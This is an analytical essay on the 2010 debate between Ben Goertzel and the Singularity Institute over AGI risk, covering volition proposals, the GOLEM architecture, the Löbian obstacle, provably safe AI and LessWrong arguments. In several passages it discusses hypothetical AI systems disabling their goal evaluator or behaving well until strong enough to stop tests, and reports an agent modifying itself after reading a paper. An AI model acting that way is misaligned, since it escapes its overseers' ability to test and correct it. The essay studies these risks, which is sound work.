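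So a 9 percent risk would still have been a strong reason to wait in 2010, but not to wait indefinitely, and Goertzel's critics could not treat it as equivalent in practice to the Scary Idea. Each of these periods doubles if an AGI would prevent only half of all deaths, as Pitt had supposed earlier that month, and shrinks if waiting removes only part of the risk.

Waiting would also be useless if a less careful group finished first. One LessWrong reader argued that the danger is greatest at both extremes of rigour, because too little leads to disaster and too much gives a careless rival time to win. Goertzel also thought humanity would not halt technological progress, whatever he or the critics of technology did. But this weakens his remark about his grandmother, because if other people were going to build AGI anyway, his stopping would delay the cures only slightly.

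## Whether an AGI can be proved safe before it runs

The institute's advice to wait for a provably safe design makes sense only if somebody can produce one. In the October 2010 essay, Goertzel explained why he doubted that anybody could. He also claimed that his own design, GOLEM, came closer to a provably Friendly AI than anything the institute had made public.

In a passage that Goertzel quoted in the blog post *Chinese Parent Theorem* (2010), Yudkowsky said he hoped to prove that a machine would try to achieve a certain goal, given its beliefs, and that it would keep this property whenever it modified itself. He did not expect to prove that it would have good effects on the physical world. The proof he hoped for would not show that the machine was safe, because it could still do terrible harm if somebody had given it the wrong goal. Yudkowsky and Goertzel each had a proposal for choosing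 the right goal.

### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, rejected programming a machine with a list of moral principles. He argued that people have hundreds of drives, and that a machine with a list of ten would ignore the rest. He also thought programmers deserved no more say than anybody else. He wanted the machine to work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and to act on that.

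In Yudkowsky's simplest example, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition. In a harder example, Fred decides to murder Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people. The machine examines Fred's mind and finds that his motive is hatred, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes to outgrow his hatred. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so the machine does not count the murder among the things Fred wants.

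Yudkowsky named three ways such an extrapolation could be unreliable. Spread is unpredictability, as when Fred has a 30 percent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when he would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the present Fred. The machine would look for wishes that many people's extrapolations shared, and a strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 percent. It would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about.

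Within two days of writing these rules about agreement, Yudkowsky doubted that they belonged in the first version. He came to see the whole scheme as a starting point, which would use humanity's extrapolated wishes to decide what should replace it. If there was too much spread and muddle, a young AI was supposed to leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut itself down in a controlled way, rather than guess.

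Nobody could have programmed coherent extrapolated volition in 2004. Yudkowsky described its central step, in which the machine uses knowledge of a person's brain to work out that person's volition, as "something complicated", and he warned that he might scrap the idea the following year. He had described the goal only in words, but a proof that a machine keeps its goal needs an exact statement of it.

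### Coherent Aggregated Volition

In March 2010 Goertzel published an alternative, *Coherent Aggregated Volition*. He began by rewriting the murder story so that Fred wants to marry a woman called Susie. Fred believes that sex appeal is no reason to marry and hopes to outgrow lust, and Susie reminds him of his mother. By the same reasoning as before, the machine concludes that he does not really want to marry her. Goertzel wrote that he would be extremely wary of any being that overruled him like this.

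The example is effective because most readers are glad to see a murder overruled and may not notice how much power they have given the machine. Yudkowsky had seen part of the problem, writing that a person helping a friend should not extrapolate past the point where the friend would readily agree, because people extrapolate badly and like to meddle. But he thought a superintelligence called for different precautions.

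Goertzel also doubted that the extrapolation would lead to a single answer, since Fred could grow into many different Freds. He had experimented with PLN, OpenCog's reasoning program, starting from a set of inconsistent beliefs and replacing them one at a time with beliefs that fitted the others better. Sometimes the final set was very different from the original, even though there was a consistent set much more like the original. He admitted that this was not quite the same as extrapolating a person.

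His own method took people's goals and beliefs roughly as they were. A computer would search for a single "gobs", his term for a goal and belief set, that was logically consistent, compact, supported by evidence, and similar on average to those that people actually held. Suppose nine people in ten want a vaccination programme, and the tenth wants to stop it because he thinks the vaccine contains a tracking chip. The computer would give his view some weight because he holds it, but would reduce that weight because the view lacks evidence.

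The result depends heavily on choices that Goertzel left open, including how to average. Suppose one candidate gobs has similarity scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 with three people, while another scores 0.6 with each of them. The ordinary average favours the first, by 0.63 to 0.60. Goertzel also mentioned averages that raise each score to some power, take the mean and then undo the power. With a power of one half, the first candidate gets only 0.54, so the second wins, and it is much closer to the third person's views. Goertzel expected groups to argue about such settings, but he considered the freedom to choose them an advantage. He suspected that Yudkowsky's proposal would have just as many settings if written down precisely.

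Aggregating present values also preserves present faults. In a society where most people accepted slavery, the method might well have endorsed it. Yudkowsky wanted extrapolation to catch this kind of error. Goertzel acknowledged his method would inherit more of humanity's bad side, but he expected its results to improve as people did. Its great advantage was that he could try a simple version immediately, on software agents with a few explicit goals. He did not claim it would make an AGI provably beneficial, and he was not sure Yudkowsky's method would either.

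Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, renamed the method Coherent Blended Volition because readers had mistaken it for plain averaging. They wanted a blend that kept enough of what mattered to each group for every group to accept it.

### How GOLEM keeps its goal

Giving an AGI a perfect goal is useless if its goals drift as it revises its own code. In August 2008, while working with the institute on OpenCog, Goertzel (2008) discussed this danger in *On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems*. He said he had not solved the problem.

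He sketched a possible solution in the March 2010 post that quoted Yudkowsky. When he described the problem to a Chinese friend, she said that such a machine needed a traditional Chinese parent, who would watch it from outside and keep nagging it about its original goals. He realised that his design already had one. He later called the design GOLEM, for Goal-Oriented LEarning Meta-Architecture, and Goertzel (2014), in *GOLEM*, presented it in an academic journal. It has these main parts:

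- The Goal Evaluator is the "parent". It scores every possible future by how well that future fulfils the goal.
- The Operating Program controls what the machine does at any given time.
- The Predictor estimates how likely a given Operating Program is to lead to a given future.
- The Searcher looks for new programs that might do a job better.
- The Historical Repository stores the machine's past states and actions and what it has observed of its surroundings.
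- The Tester checks how well a proposed Predictor would have predicted the events in the repository.
- The Metaprogram runs the whole process. It uses the Searcher to find better Operating Programs, better Predictors and better Searchers, and installs them.

The machine judges a new Operating Program by multiplying the score of each possible future by the probability that the program would lead to it, then adding up the results. Suppose the goal is a clean river, and the Goal Evaluator scores a future 1 if the river is clean and 0 if not. If the present program has a 60 percent chance of cleaning the river, its total is 0.6. The Searcher finds a program with a 70 percent chance, so the Metaprogram installs it. The Searcher then finds a program that has a 95 percent chance of cleaning the river but would also delete the Goal Evaluator. Goertzel made keeping the architecture part of the goal,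 so in this example any future without the Goal Evaluator scores 0, and the Metaprogram rejects the program.

OpenCog could supply the first versions of the replaceable parts. The machine could then become far more intelligent than OpenCog while the Goal Evaluator, the Tester and the Metaprogram stayed the same. Goertzel thought one could very likely prove that the machine would keep this architecture while pursuing its goal, assuming the Goal Evaluator works correctly and nobody interferes with the hardware. He got partway through a proof and then posted the idea as a conjecture. The 2014 abstract offers only an "informal but careful argument".

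Both assumptions are large ones. "Nobody" has to include the machine itself, which might become very good at altering hardware. The machine would have no reason to interfere as long as its Predictor correctly predicted the consequences. But the Tester checks a Predictor only against past events, and a much more capable Operating Program would do things that had never happened before. A Predictor with a perfect record could therefore fail to predict that a new program would disable the Goal Evaluator.

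Goertzel worried more about the Goal Evaluator, which has to update the details of the goal as the world changes while keeping the goal's spirit. He suspected this was the really hard problem. He suggested that the evaluator could use Coherent Aggregated Volition to consult people as they changed. But a superhuman AGI would itself change what people want, so he did not expect such a system to stay true to humanity's original goals forever.

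In *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), Goertzel distinguished a fixed GOLEM, whose core parts never change, from an adaptive one, which can change any of its parts. He thought the fixed version would be easier to prove safe. The adaptive one would learn better, and he found it peculiar to bind an advanced mind permanently to rules written by a much less advanced one. But a provably steadfast machine is meant to be bound in this way, and an adaptive GOLEM could rewrite the parts that hold it to its goal.

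### Why GOLEM was too expensive

Goertzel called GOLEM "horribly computationally inefficient". A rough calculation shows why a thorough search through possible programs is hopeless. A string of 100 bits can hold only 12 letters of ordinary text, but there are about 1.3 × 10^30 such strings. A computer that checked a billion billion per second would need about 40,000 years to check them all. A useful program is far longer than 100 bits, and GOLEM would have to judge each candidate against many possible futures.

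The version of GOLEM that seemed open to proof could not run. A version that might run would have to use shortcuts to find good programs without checking most of the others. When a reader compared the design to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement, Goertzel replied that GOLEM could use such shortcuts, but he did not know how much he would have to assume about them to prove anything interesting.

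In 2023 GOLEM was still a sketch. *OpenCog Hyperon* includes it as a simplified picture of a "relatively safe" self-modifying AI, and quotes Goertzel's answer to theorists who expect that a GOLEM able to update its goals would become megalomaniac or totally self-centred. He saw no rational reason to believe this, and his intuition was that such a system would more likely end up compassionate. He was no longer arguing from the architecture, which was the part of his work that could have led to a proof.

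### Physics, definitions and unpredictable minds

In his October essay Goertzel pointed out that mathematicians prove things about ideal computers, whereas a real AGI would run on a physical one. If physicists revised their theories, a proof that relied on the old ones might become irrelevant. He added a deliberately outlandish example, an alien race waiting for humanity to reach an IQ of 333 before coming down to eat everyone. Neither a proof nor experiments on early AGIs can rule out such aliens, so the example is no reason to prefer experiments.

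New physics is unlikely to undermine the proof Yudkowsky had in mind, which concerned events inside a processor. Ordinary hardware faults are a better reason for doubt. Rowhammer, a flaw in memory chips that became public in 2014, lets a program that repeatedly reads some data change neighbouring data it has no permission to access. Anyone who had assumed that a program could change only its own data would have been wrong about those chips.

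Goertzel described a more modest kind of proof, which would show that an AGI is safe given assumptions that some responsible party finds reasonable. He wondered whether that party would be most scientists or the institute. Such a proof can be useful even if nobody is certain of the assumptions. Suppose it rests on three assumptions, each with a 5 percent chance of being false. The chance that at least one is false is at most 15 percent, so the machine has at least an 85 percent chance of being safe. That is far too low when a failure could mean extinction, but engineers would know which three assumptions to check and could try to reduce the doubt about each.

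He also objected that human values were too fuzzy to turn "safety" or "Friendliness" into an exact goal. He thought an AGI would learn such values best from living among people, which is hard to prove anything about. This is his strongest objection. Yudkowsky's proposal would spare programmers from defining human values, but they would still have to define what humanity "would want". Experimenters have an easier task here, since a teacher can often recognise cruelty in a pupil without being able to define it, though only in behaviour the teacher sees.

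Finally, Goertzel strongly suspected that any highly intelligent system with realistic computing resources would be unpredictable to some degree. He based this on neuroscience, his practical AGI designs and his work on GOLEM. However, people can prove things about programs they cannot predict. A chess program may find moves its programmers would never have thought of, but they can still prove that it never makes an illegal one, because a short piece of code checks each move before the program plays it. This works because the rules of chess define an illegal move exactly. Whether an AGI's action is harmful depends on its effects on the world, which no short piece of code can check. If Goertzel was right, people might still prove limits on what an AGI may do, but they would be much less likely to prove what the results would be.

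In 2012 Goertzel and Pitt wrote that proving an AGI safe would probably require dramatic advances in several branches of mathematics. They believed nobody could guarantee a Friendly AI, though they said they would love to be wrong. They looked for ways to make a good outcome more likely.

### Four steps without a proof

Goertzel's alternative to looking for a proof was a programme of research much like the one he had proposed in 2004:

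1. Build early AGI systems, such as artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers, video game characters and robot butlers.
2. Study these systems by experiment, paying attention to their ethics as well as their intelligence.
3. Combine the results with conceptual work to reach a solid theory of AGI intelligence and ethics.
4. Let humanity decide together what to do next, using that theory.

People might then create a superhuman AGI, pause development because of the risks, or build the "AGI Nanny", the caretaker Goertzel had suggested to his blog readers. He argued that people would know far more by then than they did in 2010.

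An experiment in the second step might be simple. Researchers could teach an AGI toddler to share its blocks, then test whether it still shared them with a stranger, or when it had reason to think nobody was watching. If several designs failed in the same way, the researchers would have the beginnings of a theory.

A collective decision to pause is harder to imagine, and Goertzel's later work with Pitt makes it look almost impossible. They argued that governments would not ban AGI research early, because early systems would be too useful and nobody could say exactly where narrow AI ended and AGI began. A workshop of a dozen AGI experts had recently failed to agree on tests for measuring progress toward AGI. Goertzel and Pitt thought that after a dramatic demonstration, some countries would continue whatever the others did, and that a failed ban might be more dangerous than none, since it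 could leave the work to rogue nations. If they were right, humanity could reach the fourth step with an excellent theory and still be unable to carry out a decision to stop.

The AGI Nanny could enforce a pause, but it would have to be powerful enough to overrule governments and companies everywhere, so a mistake in its goals might be about as bad as one in a superhuman AGI. It would not need to keep making itself more intelligent, so its builders could leave out that ability, which makes goals hard to preserve. But they would still have to define what it should prevent, and Goertzel's objection about defining "safety" applies to that too.

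### Testing and proof

People who feared a hard takeoff had a more basic objection to the programme. Researchers would learn most about a self-improving AGI by running the complete system and letting it improve itself, but if the system were dangerous, this test could cause a disaster. A drug company can stop a trial after a few patients fall ill, but AGI researchers might be unable to stop a test in which the machine became more intelligent than they were.

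The reply is that untested software is even more dangerous. Programmers expect to find errors when they first run a program, including mistakes about what they wanted it to do. A team that relied on proof alone would run nothing until the AGI was finished, so it would discover any false assumptions when they could do the most harm.

Proof and testing can both miss the same error, as they did with binary search, a standard way of finding an item in a sorted list. The program looks at the middle of the list, discards the half that cannot contain the item, and repeats. To find the middle, it adds the first and last positions and divides by two. The usual proof that this works treats whole numbers as unlimited, but many programs store them in a form that cannot exceed about 2.1 billion. If the two positions are 1.2 billion and 1.4 billion, the sum is too large, the computer turns it into a negative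 number, and the program fails. Programmers used this version for decades. The proof ignored the limit on whole numbers, and hardly anybody tested the program on a list of more than a billion items.

Experiments with AGI toddlers may miss important behaviour that appears only in a much larger system, just as tests on short lists can miss an error that appears only with long ones. A proof that accounted for the limit on the size of numbers would have exposed the error without anyone running a long list, which is a strong argument for proof when running the larger system could kill people. But somebody had to notice that the limit mattered, and programmers often notice such things because a program has failed.

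Yudkowsky did not want to rely on proof alone either. In 2004 he wrote that he would trust a design only as far as he had seen it work. He imagined programmers adjusting the first version of his system over years before it rewrote itself completely. So the two sides differed mainly over what people could safely run before they had a theory. Some tests don't require running a whole self-improving AGI. In GOLEM, for instance, researchers could check a Predictor against old records without letting it control anything. This would tell them little about how the parts behave together, and Goertzel hoped to learn most from watching that.

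Goertzel and Pitt proposed a compromise in which the early stages of self-improvement would be slow and closely involve people, so that researchers could examine each version before allowing the next. This would work if faults appeared gradually, but not if a machine behaved well until it was strong enough to stop the tests.

### The Löbian obstacle

In 2004 Yudkowsky had called it "relatively straightforward" in theory to keep an exactly stated goal stable through self-modification. Goertzel also thought it was probably not that hard if the machine could not change some parts of itself. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, which Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff published through the institute in 2013, showed that the most obvious method fails.

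They considered a machine that acts only when it can prove, from a fixed set of axioms, that the action serves its goal. Such a machine might try to build a more intelligent successor that follows the same rule. It cannot foresee everything the successor will do, so it needs a general argument that the successor will act only on what it has proved, and that whatever it has proved is true. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb prevents the machine from proving the second part if its axioms are consistent. Löb showed that if axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove "if the axioms prove statement S, then S is true", they can also prove S itself. Axioms that could prove all their own proofs correct would therefore prove every statement, including that 0 equals 1. So a machine with consistent axioms cannot use this argument to approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does.

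The machine can avoid the problem by giving its successor slightly weaker axioms, which it can prove sound from its own. But the successor has to weaken the axioms again for the next version. A machine that began with a hundred levels of strength would run out after a hundred rewrites, and Yudkowsky wanted a guarantee that would last for a billion. He and Herreshoff found technical ways around this, but considered them only partial solutions. Any machine in the real world would also have to reason with probabilities, and they left open how such a machine should judge its successors.

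Safe self-improvement may still be possible despite this result. A fixed GOLEM would avoid the obstacle, because it chooses new programs by estimating probabilities, and people would prove from outside that its core parts stay in place. But it would then depend on the quality of its estimates. The paper describes a difficulty that was found without building anything, which suggests that the institute was right to think the problem needed theoretical work and that Yudkowsky had underestimated how much.

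### Guaranteed safe AI

The idea of proof later attracted much better-known researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They and fifteen others wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), which proposed a family of methods for giving AI systems safety guarantees. The Cognitive Revolution's *Guaranteed Safe AI*, an interview with two of their co-authors, lists the proposal's three parts: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

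An insulin pump shows how the parts fit together. The world model describes how insulin and food change a patient's blood sugar. The safety specification gives the level below which blood sugar must not fall. The verifier checks that the pump's controller will meet the specification if the world model is right. If the model leaves out exercise, which also lowers blood sugar, the controller can pass the check and still harm a patient who goes running. Goertzel had described this conditional kind of proof in 2010. Here its main assumption, the world model, is a separate part that people can examine and improve.

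Two of the authors, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, had already offered an answer to the problem of defining safety in *Provably safe systems* (2023). In a passage quoted in Downes's summary of the paper, they suggested starting with easier, well-specified requirements, such as cybersecurity and secure infrastructure, before tackling ones like "don't drive humanity extinct". For example, if terrorists used an AGI to design a deadly virus, they would still need a laboratory to make its DNA, and provably safe equipment there might block the order. This would be useful even if nobody ever defined Friendliness. But somebody would have to specify which DNA sequences are dangerous, and a cleverly designed new virus might not be on the list.

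In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark argued that even the most intelligent AI cannot do what is provably impossible. He expected that a person would write down what a tool must do, and a powerful AI would produce the tool along with a proof that it met the specification. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so people could use a simple checker instead of trusting the AI. This answers much of Goertzel and Pitt's concern about the mathematics, but a checker can only test whether the proof matches the specification and world model that people supplied.

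Goertzel responded to the 2024 proposal in May of that year with a post called "Provably Safe AGI is Potentially a Very Dangerous Concept". The title was harsher than anything he had written about proof in 2010, when he had mostly called it infeasible. But in December, in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, Goertzel (2024) still looked for a formally sound and practical way to build systems that could modify themselves beyond anything their earlier versions had foreseen while preserving certain critical features. As the title indicates, he was willing to let goals change if the change was moderated.

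Builders of self-improving programs have mostly used tests instead of proofs. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) contrasts the Gödel machine with practical systems based on large language models, which try a change and measure the result because the proofs are intractable. These measurements show whether a change helped on the measured tasks, but not whether the program will keep its goals through many more changes.

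Goertzel's own team has begun to study the ethics of such a program. His *Wild Times in the AGI Lab* describes an agent called Max, which runs on OmegaClaw, an early product of the Hyperon project. At Max's prompting, he had written a mathematical paper about honesty in highly intelligent agents. Max read the paper, applied its ideas to its own past behaviour and then, Goertzel reported, modified itself accordingly. He had hoped to make this sort of observation since 2002, but it is a single anecdote from the system's maker. If his account is right, an early AGI system changed its own conduct because of something it read, and a worse paper could as easily have changed it for the worse.

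## The LessWrong debate and the request for a written argument

Goertzel also had a simpler complaint, that nobody had written down the institute's argument. In the October 2010 essay, he wrote that he had not seen a clear logical argument for the Scary Idea anywhere, even though the people around the institute were intensely interested in rationality. He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject. He asked readers to send him a link if he had missed something, and promised to revise the essay if they did.

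Goertzel had also asked for the argument in person in 2010, when Anna Salamon gave a guest lecture in a course on the singularity that he and his father were teaching at Rutgers University. According to his account in the Muehlhauser and Goertzel dialogue, she told the students that a superhuman AGI built without an explicit theory of Friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. He asked why, and she answered that a mind picked at random would almost certainly be unfriendly. He said that nobody was proposing to build a random mind, and that he planned to give a roughly human-like machine goals that looked friendly and then raise it kindly. She replied that some risk remained, and that with such high stakes it was better to be safe than sorry.

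Goertzel said he had held similar conversations with Yudkowsky, Vassar, Emerson and others over the years. He was paraphrasing from memory, and his account doesn't include anyone else's version of these talks. But if he was right about Salamon, the hostile commenters on his blog got the strong claim from the institute's own staff.

### A donor's questions

In August 2010, two months before the essay, a LessWrong member called XiXiDu, who had given the institute money, made a similar complaint in a post titled *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?* He asked whether people expected him to "just believe Eliezer Yudkowsky", when he had already believed so many things that made sense but turned out to be wrong. He said he might know more after a few years of study.

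The post eventually drew 633 comments. XiXiDu had mentioned that the science-fiction writer Charles Stross did not seem worried. Yudkowsky first asked whether XiXiDu had done the reading. He wrote that if XiXiDu had not read enough to notice that Stross wasn't in the same league, then of course he didn't trust the institute. Goertzel said he kept getting this same answer, that the argument was somewhere in the blog and would become clear to anyone who studied it long enough.

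XiXiDu returned to the subject when LessWrong users discussed Goertzel's essay. He wanted a list of the institute's main premises, with its probability estimates and references to independent research. He wrote that if someone told him a particle collider had a 75 percent chance of destroying the world, he would ask where the 75 percent came from and what independent physicists thought. He accepted that an organisation should be working on the problem, but he thought the evidence was too weak to justify giving people nightmares, asking them for most of their money or posting Holocaust comparisons on an AI researcher's blog.

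One reader dismissed much of this as rhetorical questions. The reader agreed that more documentation would be desirable, but said the institute's supporters could reasonably believe the Scary Idea without first making XiXiDu understand it. That is true of a private belief, but it is a weaker defence for an organisation that was asking the public for donations and discouraging programmers from building AGI.

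XiXiDu probably asked for too much in wanting formulas, because nobody had data to put into them, and a formula full of guesses can look more reliable than it is. A list of premises would still have been useful, because readers could have seen which one they doubted. On 1 November he made his request in a separate post, *What I would like the SIAI to publish*.

### The documents that readers offered

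Several LessWrong members tried to find the written argument Goertzel had asked for. The closest matches were Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter on AI and global risk and his list of positions from the same year, *What I Think, If Not Why*. The reader who suggested them admitted that the argument was a little too large for one paper and that the list, as its title suggests, did not give the reasons Goertzel wanted.

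A critic went through the 44-page chapter and found little that resembled the argument. The closest passage was about how quickly intelligence might increase, and the critic found it fairly vague. The chapter contains most parts of the argument, including the space of possible minds, the ways programmers can fail and the comparison with Fermi's reactor. But readers have to put them together themselves, and Yudkowsky did not say how likely he thought each step was.

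Someone else posted a collection of links, but another critic had already read nearly all of them and was not satisfied. He called them about as consistent with one another as the Bible and said that some wrong assumptions had "become gospel". He also predicted that most people would never read them all, and that supporters would then declare those people unfit to judge. He had asked for a single, well-organised argument that started from its conclusion and worked down. A supporter invited him to name the wrong assumptions, which could have shown that the problem went deeper than presentation, but he did not list them there.

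He also suggested that the institute recruit an opponent, so that the two sides could develop the argument and the objections together. He offered to spend a great deal of time on this, and thought Goertzel would help.

One reader recommended *From mostly harmless to civilization-threatening*, a two-page paper that Kaj Sotala had just presented at a European conference. XiXiDu thought the paper gave good reasons for the institute to exist but did not support its estimates of the danger. Sotala explained in the discussion that the paper was about how an AGI might become more powerful than humanity. The paper therefore addressed only the takeoff premise in Goertzel's reconstruction, not what goals the machine would have.

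On October 31, the critic who had looked through the 44 pages wrote that "it's been a while now" and concluded that the document did not exist. Only two days had passed since Goertzel published his essay, but nobody in the discussion proved the critic wrong.

Other readers found the complaint odd. One wrote that Goertzel's summary matched what they had seen on LessWrong all along. Another voted the post down, thinking that a man as smart and well-read as Goertzel could not need every detail spelled out. After reading the whole essay, they changed their vote and agreed with most of it.

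Anyone who knew the blog well could recognise the argument and even state it briefly. In 2012 a reader of the Muehlhauser dialogue stated it clearly in a few lines, so length was no excuse for not writing it down. But Goertzel had already given a similar summary himself. He lacked the reasons for thinking each step likely, which a short list of conclusions does not provide.

### What "the default case" means

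Yudkowsky sometimes described disaster as "the default case", and LessWrong members disagreed about what that meant. A critic thought the phrase let Yudkowsky make his point without saying anything specific enough for opponents to attack. A defender took it to mean the most likely outcome unless people take steps to avoid it. For example, if you knock down a beehive, the default case is that the bees sting you, but you can avoid that by wearing a beekeeping suit.

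The critic answered that, by this standard, any new application crashes by default, and that software companies know this and test their products. He imagined a salesman warning customers that their next operating system upgrade would by default ruin their computers, then offering them his special backup software. He asked why an AGI shouldn't have quality control too.

The defenders agreed that it should. One wrote that this was the whole point of the Scary Idea, because nobody yet knew how to check whether an AI was Friendly. Another reader thought the critic was too impressed by ordinary software, since people mostly see the usable programs and forget the many that crash less often but do nothing anyone wants. LessWrong itself had discussed debate tools that nobody ever used for a real debate.

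The two sides were defending different claims. The claim that an AGI would probably be dangerous if its builders took no precautions is easy to accept, but the Scary Idea also covers builders like Goertzel, who planned to choose the machine's goals, teach it and study it before going further. To apply "the default case" to him, the institute had to show that these precautions would fail. Nobody had any experience with AGI toddlers that could show this. A supporter could compare the precautions to a beekeeper's thin shirt, but people know from experience that bees can sting through thin shirts.

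### The value of one more theorist

Some supporters made an argument that held even if the Scary Idea was unlikely. One reader had said that building a computer with the abilities of a mouse would be slow, harmless and very interesting work. A supporter asked that reader to consider where one more person would do the most good. Many people were working on AI, machine learning and related subjects, but the supporter wrote that nobody was working on "preference theory", a formal understanding of people's goals and of what they would become on reflection.

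"Nobody" was an exaggeration, since the institute had people thinking about the theory of goals, but having a few hardly changes the argument. Suppose AGI needs 100,000 researcher-years and 5,000 people are working on it, so they will finish in 20 years. Suppose the theory needs only 200 researcher-years but just four people are working on it, so they will finish in 50. If one AI researcher switches to the theory, it arrives ten years earlier and AGI arrives about a day and a half later. The theory would still arrive 20 years after AGI, and it would take ten theorists to finish on time.

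This assumes that theorists can do the work before anyone knows what an AGI will look like, and people outside LessWrong doubted they could. In February 2011 an interviewer from GiveWell told the institute that unfriendly AI was an existential risk, and that a Friendly AI would be astronomically beneficial if somebody could create it first. But the interviewer was still wondering whether to advise the institute's existing donors to keep giving.

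Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) discussed the same doubt at length in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*. Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, compared the institute's research to designing Facebook before the Internet was in use. He expected people to develop better tools for thinking about intelligence long before AGI arrived, and these might make the earlier work useless. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, joined the call and was more sceptical. He thought the ideas of friendly and unfriendly AI were so vague that they would most likely not apply at all to what actually happened.

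Tallinn had compared the institute's work to defusing a bomb. Amodei replied that there might be no bomb, or that the actions people associated with defusing it might be the most likely to set it off. Tallinn put the chance of dying in an AGI disaster above 10 percent, and said this gave him the attitude of someone with a terminal illness, who looks for a cure even if the timing is bad.

Karnofsky also described a kind of AGI that the institute's research might not help with. It would work like Google Maps, which tells drivers how to reach a place but does not drive the car. Someone would enter a goal, the program would report which actions were likely to achieve it, and the person would decide what to do. Karnofsky worried less about such a program's own goals than about a human using it to gain control of the world. Tallinn thought this arrangement would be unstable, because anyone could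 connect a simple second program that repeatedly requested the best next action and carried it out. He agreed that research on Friendliness would probably not help much once such a machine existed, though it might still help beforehand by making it more likely that somebody built a Friendly AI first.

Even if one more theorist was worth a great deal, that did not mean Goertzel's programmers should stop. In the example, if all of them had quit without becoming theorists, AGI would have arrived a few days or weeks later.

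### Careful builders and careless rivals

One reader remarked in the LessWrong discussion that both too little rigour and too much lead to disaster, reasoning that if other people will build AGI anyway, a careful builder who stops may make things worse. The same reader complained that the institute's defenders talked only about the chance of success and ignored the time it would take. Another reader wrote that while one team searched for a proof, a second team might produce a working machine, after which it would no longer matter whether the first team's machine was friendly.

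The effect of stopping depends on how careful the rivals are. Suppose a careful team's AGI would have a 9 percent chance of ending the human race, and there is an 80 percent chance that rivals will build one if the team stops. If the rivals are equally careful, stopping leaves a risk of 7.2 percent, so the team should stop. If the rivals' AGI would carry a 20 percent risk, stopping leaves a risk of 16 percent, so the team should build. The two choices are equally dangerous when the rivals' AGI would carry an 11.25 percent risk.

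These figures assume that the first AGI prevents all the others, perhaps because its owners use it to stop anyone else. Without that assumption, a careful team only adds another danger. If the rivals are equally likely to go ahead whatever the team does, and their AGI carries a 20 percent risk, the total risk is about 24 percent when the team builds and 16 percent when it doesn't. Goertzel's AGI toddler could not have stopped the rivals, and OpenCog's public code might have helped them. To use this argument, he needed the AGI Nanny or something equally powerful.

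The calculation also gives every team a reason to build. If five teams each estimate their own risk at 9 percent and every other team's at 20 percent, all five will decide to build, and at least four of them must be wrong to think they are the most careful.

One LessWrong reader proposed a compromise between racing and waiting. His project would build an AGI but would not let it improve itself until he had a proof. He was pretty sure this was safer than building no AGI until the proof existed, because his project would have a better chance of staying a year or so ahead of a reckless one that allowed self-improvement at once. He also hoped a few dozen AGIs with IQs between 180 and 220 could find the proof in about a year, with humans checking it. He admitted he had no idea how to limit the AIs that other people built.

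Another reader, who did not much mind whether the future was human, concluded that caution makes a builder's AGI more likely to be friendly but less likely to be the one that decides the future. Somebody who cares most about deciding the future might therefore ignore the warning and hope that competitors take it seriously. A supporter of the institute answered that building the wrong superintelligence yourself has the same consequences as letting someone else build it. The answer is sound, but it will persuade only people who think their own AGI would probably be the wrong one.

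The institute's defenders also answered the race argument. One wrote that nobody would release an AI he expected to wipe out humanity, so most of the danger probably came from well-meaning people who made mistakes, and warnings could make them more careful. In this view, the institute did not need to win a race, because its goal was only to make sure that the first superintelligence was Friendly. It could work out the theory while AGI was still far away and give it to every project.

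A critic then quoted an earlier statement by the institute, which said that somebody had to build a Friendly AI and added, "That's us." He asked whether the institute had announced a change in that position. The position apparently hadn't changed, because a few months later the institute told GiveWell that it was laying the groundwork for a project to build one, which could cost several million dollars a year.

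### What outsiders thought

Goertzel had named Robin Hanson, Nick Bostrom and Ray Kurzweil as informed people who rejected the Scary Idea. He was right about Hanson, who wrote in a passage that a LessWrong reader quoted that he was "pretty skeptical about a very local hard takeoff scenario", in which one unnoticed machine in a basement takes over the world within a month. Hanson thought that even if this could happen, the machine's creators had only a remote chance of constraining it with a provably friendly design, and that a small, secretive team was even less likely to find such a design. He saw little point in trying to coordinate against such a takeoff any time soon.

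Hanson therefore doubted both the danger and the institute's remedy. His doubts about the remedy count against giving the institute money, but they would not reassure anyone who still believed in the danger, since a catastrophe is worse if it cannot be avoided.

Bostrom's case is less clear, and LessWrong readers had left it unsettled. Tallinn later quoted him as saying that making a dumb system smarter makes it safer, and that "when smart, smarter is more dangerous." This sounds closer to Yudkowsky's view than to that of Goertzel, who expected to learn about safety from dumb systems. Nobody in the discussion disputed Kurzweil's place on the list or cited a passage in which he examined the argument.

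A commenter cited a broader sample of opinion, a poll at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks. It had put the existential risk from machine intelligence at 5 percent, even though the people who chose to attend were probably unusually worried. The commenter contrasted this estimate with Yudkowsky's 2005 statement that everyone would die if Novamente succeeded, and thought Yudkowsky was highly overconfident.

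Somebody replied that the two estimates were about different events. Attendees had estimated the chance that people would create an AI and that it would then turn out badly, while Yudkowsky was assuming that Goertzel had already finished his. The correction matters, but the poll still counts against the Scary Idea. If attendees thought AGI had a 50 percent chance of arriving in the period, their 5 percent estimate implies a 10 percent risk once it did. For that estimate to imply a 90 percent risk, they would have to think AGI had less than a 6 percent chance of arriving.

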